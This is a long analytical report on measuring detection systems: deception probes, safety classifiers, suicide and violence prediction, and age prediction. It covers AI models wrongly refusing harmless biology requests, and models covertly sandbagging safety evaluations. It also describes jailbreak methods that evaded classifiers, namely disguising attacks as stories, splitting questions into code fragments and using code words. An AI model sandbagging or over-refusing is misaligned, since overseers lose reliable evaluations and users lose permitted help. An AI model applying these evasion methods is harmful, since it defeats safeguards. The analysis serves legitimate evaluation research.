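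Training on more varied data restored most of the accuracy. Kumar trained a new probe on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested it on the other four.

| Probe for the largest model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain answers, but reading a different layer | 0.921 |
| Reading that layer and trained on four styles as well | 0.983 |

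Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data, but most of the recovery appears without the broader training, apparently because the second experiment used a different layer of the model. Training on the extra styles added only 0.062. The recovery is still good news for probes, but someone who picks the wrong layer could have a nearly useless detector without knowing it.

Kumar measured AUROC separately within each style, so a probe could get a perfect AUROC on pirate answers even if it gave all of them higher scores than plain answers. A threshold set on plain answers would then flag honest pirate answers too.

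The study is a single-author preprint on one family of models, which Kumar instructed to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were actually correct, and the two probes Kumar checked detected these correct answers about as well as the false ones. The probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie, which real deception may not involve.

A change of subject can reverse how a probe ranks honest and deceptive answers. When Kumar applied the largest model's probe to the honesty test MASK, the probe's AUROC was 0.147, so it scored honest answers above deceptive ones about 85% of the time.

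### Whose false alarms set the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. They weighted wrong flags on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and wrong flags on harmless security questions at 2. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that Google should almost never flag ordinary requests, but that occasional mistakes on security questions are acceptable.

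That may be reasonable for a general chatbot, but it places most of the burden on people who work in security. The data used to set the threshold contained no harmless security questions, so the small weight given to these questions could affect only the final scoring. To sell the model to security firms, a company would have to choose the threshold again using data that included those customers' requests.

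A screening system can also refuse less often in use than its designers planned. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two of Anthropic's screening systems so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real queries to Claude, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference between systems set to the same target on the same data.

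### People who adapt

Attackers change their requests once they know a classifier is screening them. In Google's test, a language model rewrote plain attacks as stories, and the selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. A separate check confirmed that the model's replies were still harmful.

Anthropic's first classifiers read inputs and outputs separately. Attackers split a harmful question into pieces hidden in computer code, or used code words that made the answer look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

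Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. A classifier that misses disguised requests may therefore still make an attack harder.

Innocent users also adapt. Anthropic warns users of Sonnet 4.5 that encoded text, git commit hashes (codes that identify versions of a program) and biology content can trigger its filters, and advises them to explain any encoded text and simplify long instructions. If they follow this advice, the false positive rate will fall even though the classifier is no better, but attackers can read the advice too.

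### Refusals on real traffic

Several published rates come from Anthropic's real traffic, but they have different units and denominators.

| Classifier | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | about 44% | Refused Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38 percentage points | Extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 |
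| Improved version, broader rules (Sharma and colleagues) | about 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Later two-stage system (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% | Flagged queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month |

The prototype shows that a detection result can be misleading when reported without the false alarm rate. More than 3,000 hours of attacks produced no jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but the classifier also refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The improved version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of 5,681 new jailbreak attempts while refusing far less ordinary traffic.

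The later system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as a large improvement on 0.38%, but that earlier figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, for a classifier with different rules. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages were that it needed much less computation and had the lowest measured rate of serious weaknesses.

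The 0.05% is also a flag rate, which includes any correct flags. The paper doesn't give the number of queries or how many of the flagged ones were harmless. At that rate, a million queries would produce 500 flags. If ten of the million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, 98% of its flags would be wrong, but it would have refused only 0.049% of harmless queries.

OpenAI also screens in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether content relates to a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines what the first one flags. A working biologist would trigger the first stage repeatedly, so the second stage's false positive rate among biologists matters more than its rate among all users.

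### Researchers who are blocked

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist and a classifier wrongly refuses 20% of those. These refusals would make up only 0.02% of all queries, so the overall refusal rate could still be as low as 0.05%.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins.

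| Model | Refused to assess a toxin | Refused to assess a harmless sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxin sequences as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless ones, so caution doesn't require a high rate of wrongful refusals. A researcher who switched from one model to the other could see a very different rate of wrongful refusals.

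The test also shows that the measured detection rate depends heavily on what counts as a flag. A model that refuses to look at a sequence hasn't necessarily recognised it as dangerous. Across the 844 records, counting refusals as warnings rather than excluding them changed the detection rate by a factor of about ten. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found the same problem in a system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in text. Under one counting rule, a single run had a false positive rate of 11.70% and a detection rate of 94.77%. Under another, the same run had rates of 1.51% and 0.80%. The system also sent 68.5% of its traffic to a human reviewer, which those rates don't show.

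Anthropic openly accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5. It says it knew the safeguard would often block legitimate biology requests and send them to a less capable model, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained on social media that the word "cancer" triggered the safeguard. One complaint can't establish an error rate, but Anthropic could test the safeguard on similar requests.

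Anthropic also had safeguards on requests about developing advanced AI models, and at first it hid them from users. It later apologised and told Fortune that it would make them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Hidden safeguards make errors harder to measure, because a researcher who gets a worse answer without explanation can't report a wrongful block.

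Some blocks on researchers may be correct. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone making a weapon could ask many of the same questions, and that a large project can be split into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. In such cases, no person or classifier can tell from the request alone whether to block it. Checking who the user is and where they work might help more than training the classifier further.

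### Checks after launch

Before a new classifier blocks anyone, a company can run it in *shadow mode*, where it scores real requests without affecting the replies. Cunningham and colleagues did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They learned the flag rate and the share of traffic that the first stage sent to the second, about 5.5%, which determines much of the cost. If experts also read a random sample of the flags, the company can estimate how many are right. But it can't see how users would respond to a refusal, since nobody receives one, and reviewing flags doesn't reveal the attacks the classifier missed.

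To find those, someone has to examine requests that the classifier did not flag. A random audit can uncover types of misuse that nobody anticipated, but it requires staff to read innocent people's conversations. When misuse is rare, even a large sample may contain none.

A company with a two-stage system can look for missed attacks by running the second classifier on a random sample of requests that the first stage let through, so that people need to read only the requests it flags. This would reveal attacks that only the first stage misses, but not those that both miss. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate language model differed more in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two language models did, so a probe and a language model probably miss fewer of the same attacks.

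Staff can also plant harmful test requests and count how many the system catches. If it catches 180 of 200, its sensitivity to that kind of request is probably between about 85% and 94%. The result may not apply to other kinds, as the difference between plain attacks and stories shows, so staff have to update the planted requests as attackers change their methods. Planted requests can also test human reviewers, provided the reviewers can't recognise them. Planted requests don't measure how common real attacks are, and the company has to exclude them from its counts of flags.

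All these estimates can become outdated when the underlying model changes. A probe reads one model's activations, so a new model usually needs a new probe and a new threshold. Even retraining on the same data can matter. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from different random starting points, and individual results could vary substantially. After each update, a developer should therefore rerun a fixed set of labelled cases to see what the update changed, and add recent cases to see how the detector handles current traffic. With only new cases, the developer couldn't tell whether the detector or the traffic had changed.

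Traffic can also change between updates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic alarm for such changes on four safety classifiers. It detected 91.5% of the changes but also went off in 45 of 800 comparison streams (5.6%) where nothing had changed. If a company used it weekly and traffic changed in one week out of 50, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. A correct alarm would show only that the traffic had changed, and staff would still have to label new cases to find out whether the classifier's error rates had too.

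## Whether flags on users predict what users do

A company that calls the police about a user is acting on a prediction, which can be checked only against what the user later does outside the chat. Psychiatrists have tried to predict suicide for decades, so their results give some idea of how well flags on chatbot users could work.

### Waiting for the outcome

Serious acts are rare even among people at high risk. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model that scored patients' risk from their medical records. Of the patients who saw mental health specialists and had scores in the top 5%, 0.26% died by suicide within 90 days. Researchers would have to follow about 3,800 such patients to expect ten deaths, and a count of ten would still be compatible with any true rate between about 0.12% and 0.48%.

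Many acts also go unobserved. Someone may survive a suicide attempt without going to hospital, and a chatbot company seldom learns what happened to a user who stopped writing. If a follow-up study discovered only half of all later acts, and was equally likely to discover those of flagged and unflagged users, the measured PPV would be half the true one, but the measured sensitivity would be unaffected. In practice, people look harder at flagged users, which inflates the measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 users commit a serious act and the detector had flagged 50 of them. If investigators learn about 45 of those 50 but only 15 of the rest, the measured sensitivity will be 45 out of 60, or 75%, when the true figure is 50%.

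Intervening on flagged users changes the outcome that would have tested the flag. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged users would have carried out an attack, and police visits stop eight of them. Only two attacks follow, so a flag with a PPV of 10% appears to have a PPV of 2%. More effective visits make the flag look less accurate, so a company that judged its flags by the attacks that followed might abandon a policy that was saving lives. Hospital data have a milder version of this problem, because doctors treat the patients they think are in danger.

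### Starting from the people who acted

Instead of waiting for outcomes, researchers can start with known attackers, or with people who have died by suicide, and look back for warning signs. If they find that 80 of 100 attackers had told somebody about their plans, they can estimate the sign's sensitivity but not its false positive rate. The likelihood ratio is only 2 if 40% of comparable people who never attack anyone talk in the same way, but 100 if 0.8% do. Hindsight can also inflate the sensitivity estimate.

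Adding a comparison group helps, but the results depend a lot on who is in it. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of computer models that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Some were case-control studies, in which researchers pick a group of people who harmed themselves and a group who did not. Others were cohort studies, which take a whole population of patients, most of whom will never harm themselves. The pooled results for self-harm were quite different between the two types of study.

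| Design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control (13 estimates) | 0.93 | 82% | 91% |
| Cohort (20 estimates) | 0.80 | 46% | 95% |

The studies tested different models on different patients, so study design may not explain the whole gap. But the spectrum effect could easily contribute, since one of the case-control studies compared healthy people with people who had come to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt.

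Case-control studies also produce high PPVs, because the researchers decide how common the outcome is in their samples. In a study of 600 children in US emergency departments, 47% of the sample had harmed themselves and 90% of the model's flags were right. The model's likelihood ratio was about 10. Spittal and colleagues found an average base rate of 2.1% for self-harm in cohort studies. At that rate, only about 18% of the model's flags would be right.

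### Predicting suicide from medical records

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known review of suicide prediction models. It covers 17 cohort studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event was "near 0".

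The flags still carry some information. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year, according to the figure Spittal and colleagues use, so a group in which 1% die is at far higher risk than average. Only part of that difference is due to the models, though. SPRC's *Suicide Prediction Modeling* (2020), a summary of the review for people who work in suicide prevention, notes that many of the studies used patients who were already at increased risk.

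*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* shows what a clinic could expect at different thresholds. These are its results for suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit to a mental health specialist.

| Visits flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Top 5% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 3.6% |
| Top 25% | 79.2% | 2.0% |
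| Top 50% | 92.1% | 1.1% |

A clinic that wanted one in ten of its flags to be correct would miss five-sixths of the attempts. It would have to flag half of all visits to catch 92% of the attempts.

The model predicted suicide deaths about as well as attempts (AUROC 0.861 and 0.851), but deaths were more than 20 times rarer. The figures imply that about 27 of every 100,000 visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Flagging the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk would pick out 5,000 of those 100,000, and 13 of the 5,000 would be followed by a suicide in that period.

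More elaborate modelling has not helped much. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a combination of three models using detailed information about when events happened had the highest AUROC for attempts, at 0.858, but every model tested scored at least 0.846. At the top 1% of scores, the combination had a sensitivity of 18% and a PPV of 11%, compared with 16% and 10% for a simpler model.

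The newer review by Spittal and colleagues reaches much the same conclusion as the 2019 review. In cohort studies, the models had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, so they missed more than half the people who went on to harm themselves. Their PPVs were 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, higher than the 1% in the earlier review mainly because the patients were different. A likelihood ratio of 10, about the highest average for the models, gives very different PPVs in groups with different base rates.

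| Population and outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Chatbot users as a whole are closest to the top row. A year is also far too long a period for judging whether an emergency response is needed. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. For a flag with a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV falls from 58% over the year to 30% over the four weeks. It would be lower still for the next night, which is the period that matters when deciding whether to send the police.

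The review's figures for people cleared by the models in cohort studies look wrong. It reports that 96% of them did not harm themselves, at a base rate of 2.1%. Clearing everyone would be right 97.9% of the time, so any model that carries information should do better than that. The review's likelihood ratio for people without a flag implies about 98.7%. Any mistake here doesn't affect the PPVs, which agree with the likelihood ratios and base rates.

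### Are the models good enough to use?

Spittal and colleagues think the models are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals offer every patient who has self-harmed an assessment of their needs, treatment for the causes that can be changed, and follow-up care. This requires no prediction, at least where there are few enough patients to help them all.

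Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful, although they strongly criticise most of the research. They found 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of them on new data. Every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Still, five models performed well on new data, and the paper notes the argument that mental health services with limited resources have to rank patients somehow. Clinicians now do this by judgement. Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, go further, arguing that the models are ready but that there are too few shared systems for evaluating, choosing and maintaining them.

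The two sides are partly measuring different things. Seyedsalehi and colleagues look at whether a model ranks people correctly by risk and whether its probabilities are accurate (*calibration*). If a model gives 1,000 people a 2% risk of self-harm and about 20 of them harm themselves, it is well calibrated, even though 98% of them do not. A well-calibrated 2% estimate can help someone decide whether to make a phone call, but it probably can't help them decide whom to confine in a hospital.

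Researchers checked calibration for only 9% of the models when developing them. Developers of 41 models changed the mix of cases in the training data so that suicidal behaviour looked more common than it is. This can help a model learn, but only one of the 41 was later corrected to the real base rate. If half the training cases involve suicidal behaviour and the real base rate is 2%, a predicted risk of 80% should be about 7.5%. A chatbot company that trains a classifier on equal numbers of alarming and harmless conversations will have the same problem if it reads the scores as probabilities.

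A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot offer each of them an assessment, so it has to rank them before its staff can act. Unlike a hospital, it usually lacks a user's diagnoses and history of suicide attempts, but it may have an explicit statement, written an hour ago, that the user intends to die. Such a statement could easily have a likelihood ratio above 10. To measure the ratio, the company would have to link flagged and unflagged accounts to medical and death records, which would seriously intrude on the privacy of people who came to it for something else.

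### Clinicians' ratings of risk

A quicker way to test a suicide-risk detector is to have clinicians rate the risk each message suggests and treat their ratings as correct. This tests whether the detector agrees with clinicians, but not whether either can predict what the writer will do.

Clinicians do not predict suicide attempts very well, even when they have met the patient. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* followed high-risk patients in a study of 1,818 people. About 13% attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. The clinicians' assessments had an AUROC of only 0.67 for the first month and 0.60 for six months. A classifier that reproduced those assessments perfectly would do no better. Models based on medical records did slightly better than the clinicians.

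Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That figure is even further from a measure of prediction, because two clinicians can agree completely on the best reply to a message without knowing how much danger its author is in.

A 2026 test of ChatGPT used the same kind of label. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that ChatGPT then missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the institute, which is part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of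 them needed a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in reply to 23% of these, down from 33% before the launch, and mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional in 58%, down from 68%.

The fall is worrying, because the psychiatrists set a reasonable standard for what a child in that situation should hear. But no suicidal person wrote the prompts, so there was no later conduct that could confirm the rating. A model may also recognise the danger without giving a hotline number. When one test account described a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, ChatGPT correctly treated these as signs of physical danger and told the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. A full measure of the detector would also include how often it gave crisis advice in response to the other 189 prompts.

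The institute separately tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced alerts. If a dozen accounts were independent trials, a system that alerted parents in more than about 22% of such cases would be unlikely to miss all of them. But the trials may not have been independent, because the same delay could have affected many accounts. OpenAI told Engadget that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may also have delayed them. Either problem could prevent a parent from learning in time that a child is in danger.

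### Threat assessment and leakage

Specialists who assess threats of violence usually use *structured professional judgement*. The assessor goes through a fixed list of warning signs, which makes it harder to overlook something, and then reaches a conclusion about the whole case. An actuarial scale instead adds up points and converts the total into an estimate of risk.

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a structured list for assessing people who may carry out an attack alone. It has eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, and ten longer-term characteristics. Its publisher, MHS, tells assessors to mark each as present or absent but not to count them, because the instrument has no norms for converting a count into a level of risk. A company that had a language model look for the 18 signs and flagged everyone with five or more would be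 using the list against its publisher's instructions.

One warning behaviour is *leakage*, which means telling a third party about a plan to do harm. Alarming messages to a chatbot resemble leakage, though a chatbot, unlike a friend, doesn't know the person well enough to tell whether he is serious. Attackers often turn out to have told somebody about their plans, but the evidence that leakage distinguishes them from other worrying people is weaker.

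MHS's *Innovative Approaches to Safety* describes a 2014 study in which Reid Meloy, the psychologist who created TRAP-18, and his colleagues compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern. Five behaviours were significantly more frequent among the shooters:

- "pathway", or researching and preparing an attack
- fixation on a person or cause
- identification with earlier attackers or with the role of a warrior
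- "novel aggression", a first act of violence unrelated to the eventual target
- "last resort", the belief that no option but violence is left

MHS does not list leakage among its examples, perhaps because telling somebody something alarming is often what makes a school concerned about a student. If 90% of the shooters and 80% of the other students who raised concern had done this, leakage would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 among students of concern, even if it was extremely rare among ordinary students.

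Nearly every flagged user in a reviewer's queue has written a violent message, because that is what got them flagged, so the reviewer needs some other sign to tell likely attackers from the rest. Suppose preparation for an attack is visible in the chats of 80% of true attackers and 20% of other flagged users. Seeing it would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a flagged user's risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 250.

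Those percentages are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from a statistically significant difference between two groups. Meloy and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with terrorist attackers and other people of concern to national security. Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, lists that study under the suitably modest title *Some TRAP-18 indicators discriminate between terrorist attackers and other subjects of national security concern*. In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy makes broader claims, including that the instrument gives accurate estimates of risk. He cites excellent agreement between assessors, but assessors can agree and all be wrong. Some of the supporting studies are "postdictive", meaning they apply the list to people whose acts are already known. A more recent study put the warning signs of 125 lone terrorists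 in order of time, which can show which signs tend to come last before an attack. Because the sample included no harmless people, the study can't show how many of them have the same signs.

Some of the warning behaviours on the list should also appear in chat logs. A user who asks about the opening hours of a particular building, its exits and the price of ammunition is showing pathway behaviour whether he asks a search engine or a chatbot. Fixation might be easier to see in months of conversation than in an interview. But neighbours, teachers or the police are more likely to witness novel aggression.

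Fiction, role-play and anger are a bigger problem. A novelist writing about a school shooter will research weapons, have the character admire earlier killers and write a speech about having no way out, so the chat can contain three or four warning behaviours that belong to a fictional character. This is common among chatbot users but was presumably uncommon among the students in Meloy's comparison, so likelihood ratios measured on people under investigation are probably too high for chats. Signs that connect the story to the user's own life, such as a map of the user's school or a photograph of a real gun, should be more reliable.

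### Can a reviewer spot a lie?

When a user says that a violent scene is for a novel, the writing itself may give a reviewer very little evidence of whether this is true. The Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly received advice from ChatGPT to disguise violence as fiction.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to write arguments for statements they were given and to report what they really believed. They counted a text as deceptive if its author didn't believe it, even if it was factually correct. In their first German collection, participants reported their beliefs after writing. Because arguing for a position can persuade the writer of it, participants in a second German collection and an English one reported their beliefs before and after writing.

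Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying in text, including fewer words like "I" and "me", less detail about time and place, and simpler sentences. In the new collections, these signs had almost no correlation with deception. Simple classifiers, trained language models and large language models that follow instructions all performed near chance on the new collections, although some of them did well on older collections of lies.

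Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the earlier successes came from how researchers had gathered the texts. Some collections, for example, combined honest hotel reviews from real customers with fake ones by paid writers. A classifier could do well on these by learning to distinguish customers from paid writers. The signs that did correlate with lying also varied between the older collections, as one would expect if they reflected how each collection was made rather than lying.

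The large language models, including the larger ones, were biased towards calling texts truthful. Asking them to reason step by step biased them towards calling texts deceptive instead. Their explanations show that they often relied on whether a statement was factually correct. This doesn't help with a claim like "I'm writing a novel", because the text doesn't contain the facts needed to check it.

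The participants had little to gain or lose, and they argued about general statements instead of hiding a plan. Someone who conceals a planned attack for months has more to keep track of and may make mistakes, so the study doesn't prove that lies in chats are undetectable. But a company that claims its classifier can recognise a false claim of fiction should have to test it on new users and new kinds of text. A reviewer would usually do better to check whether the user has written more of the supposed novel.

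### A flag that a passport can check

ChatGPT also flags users it predicts are under 18. Age is much easier to verify than a plan, so age prediction shows how a flag on users performs when its accuracy can, at least in principle, be checked. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as account age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. An adult who gets them by mistake can have them removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟*, Persona may ask for a government identity document instead or as well, depending on the country.

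The main published error rate for ChatGPT's age-prediction system comes from a leak. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites this rate alongside a figure of about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would be treating about 12 million minors as adults. The number could be lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the protections without any prediction. It could also be higher if the number of users has grown faster than the system has improved, and the error rate may be well above average among teenagers who lie about their age.

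The error rate for adults is unknown. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age, but complaints don't show how common the error is. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users under 18 and 900 million adults, and flags 88% of the minors. If it wrongly flags 1% of adults, about 91% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 5%, about 66% are right, and 45 million adults are put in the teenage version. These PPVs are far higher than any in suicide prediction, mostly because one user in ten in this example is a minor.

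Identity checks help OpenAI find and correct some of its false positives, because adults placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT have a reason to prove their age. The checks reveal almost nothing about its misses, since a 15-year-old treated as an adult has every reason to keep quiet. OpenAI could measure the misses by offering a random sample of users a reward for verifying their age, although minors who had lied would probably be the least willing to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), an opinion piece by a researcher at RAND, a policy research institute, criticises OpenAI for launching the teenage version without publishing the proportion of teenagers its system identifies.

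The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to test this from outside. According to *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* in The Indian Express, testers registered accounts as adults and over a week sent 982 prompts that mentioned middle school, puberty, homework and lifts from parents. In some prompts they said outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

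This is a poor result for a system meant to use stated age as a signal, but it doesn't imply that the system misses every teenager who registers as an adult. The system classifies accounts, and the 982 prompts came from a smaller number of them. Testers' new accounts may also lack the history and the late-night or after-school activity of a real teenager's account.

Mistakes about a user's age now have more serious consequences. Rijo reports that OpenAI will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. A teenager the system mistakes for an adult can still get these details, subject to the limits on adults, and an adult hunter it mistakes for a teenager cannot.

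### Unequal errors across groups

The evidence of unequal errors is best for models that predict suicide risk. Psychiatric News (2021) reports a study suggesting that these models may be less accurate for people who identify as Black, American Indian or Alaskan Native. Lower accuracy can mean more missed cases, more false flags or both. Missed patients get no offer of help, and falsely flagged patients may get an intervention they didn't need.

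There isn't enough evidence to say whether the models work in most of the world. Only 6% of the models and validations that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed came from outside North America, Europe and Australia, and 90% of the tests on new data used US data.

Deception detectors could easily treat people unequally. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivist cultures used more. A classifier that learned the first pattern would apply it in the wrong direction to the second group. People writing in a second language also tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which resemble the supposed signs of deception even when the accounts are true.

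Flags for violence and self-harm in chats may plausibly have similar problems, but this is conjecture. A classifier trained mainly on English might miss a threat in Portuguese slang, or take a common exaggeration in another language literally. People in some communities may joke about death more often than people in others. Teenagers who play shooting games probably set off violence classifiers more often than retired people do.

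Even with equal false positive rates, a flag can be more reliable in one group than in another. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% in two groups, and the condition affects 2% of the first and 1% of the second. About 17% of the flags in the first group are right, but only 9% in the second. A company could raise the threshold for the second group until the PPVs matched, but then it would miss more of that group's true cases. As long as the base rates differ and the detector makes some false alarms, it can't have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV in both groups. Someone has to decide which of these is most important to equalise for a given action. For a police visit, there is a strong case for the false positive rate, because it is each innocent person's risk of being flagged.

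Companies could measure some of these differences without knowing what any user later did. They could compare how often clinicians or threat assessors fluent in each language agree with the classifier's flags, and how often they find something worrying in conversations it didn't flag. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2%, a company would need about 2,300 harmless conversations from each group. Collecting that many is easy in English, but enough qualified readers could be hard to find for a language with few speakers.

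## What evidence justifies which action

Doctors who screen apparently healthy people expect many false positives, so they want more than an accurate test before they begin. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, which Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968, sets out the ten criteria that became the standard. Only two are about the test, and the rest are about the disease, its treatment and the service that handles the results.

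A chatbot company that scans conversations for signs of violence is also running a screening programme, as is a developer that checks each new model for sandbagging. The table applies the ten criteria to OpenAI's flags for violence and to the methods in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game.

| Criterion | Risk of violence in a user | Suspected sandbagging in a model |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Met | Met: a hidden ability can lead to weak safeguards |
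| An accepted treatment exists | Unknown: police visits may or may not prevent attacks | Partly met: further training on correct answers |
| Facilities exist for diagnosis and treatment | Unknown: depends on the local police and health services | Partly met: outside evaluators often can't retrain the model |
| There is a recognisable early stage | Partly met: some attackers write about their plans | Unknown |
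| A suitable test exists | Unknown: OpenAI gives no error rates | Unmet: the team classified two of five models correctly at best |
| People find the test acceptable | Disputed | Met: no user's privacy is at stake |
| The course of the condition is understood | Unmet: few data on how many who write about a plan attempt it | Unmet: most known cases are models that researchers trained or told to underperform |
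| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Partly met: "imminent and credible" risk, with no published threshold | Unmet |
| The cost is in proportion | Unknown | Probably met: retraining a copy is cheap |
| Screening is continuous | Met | Partly met: every new model needs new tests |

Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat a disease was perhaps the most important criterion for screening. The flag for violence does badly on this criterion. The flag for sandbagging does better because a developer can retrain a copy of every model on correct answers without first deciding which models are sandbagging. Spittal and colleagues would similarly offer care to every patient who has self-harmed.

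A clean result on a sandbagging test is a poor reason to relax a safeguard, because the test can miss covert sandbagging. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was doing this on some safety-related tasks.

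Wilson and Jungner's criteria are a fair test of scanning everybody's conversations, even if they don't settle what to do about a user who names a victim and a date. Someone could object that Wilson and Jungner mainly had slow diseases in mind, and that this user is arguably an emergency, like a patient who collapses at the hospital door and is treated without anyone consulting the criteria. But the company found him only by scanning everybody else's conversations as well.

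### What a validation study has to report

A company has to publish a study of its test to show that the test is suitable. Medical journals use STARD 2015, a checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Of its 30 items, the following matter most here.

| STARD item | OpenAI's flags for violence | The sandbagging game |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Met: selecting conversations for human review | Met: informing a decision to deploy |
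| How researchers chose the cases | Unmet | Met: the red team built them |
| Enough detail to repeat the test | Unmet: OpenAI names only types of tool | Partly met: much depended on the team's judgement |
| The ground truth, and why researchers chose it | Unmet | Met: performance with the password |
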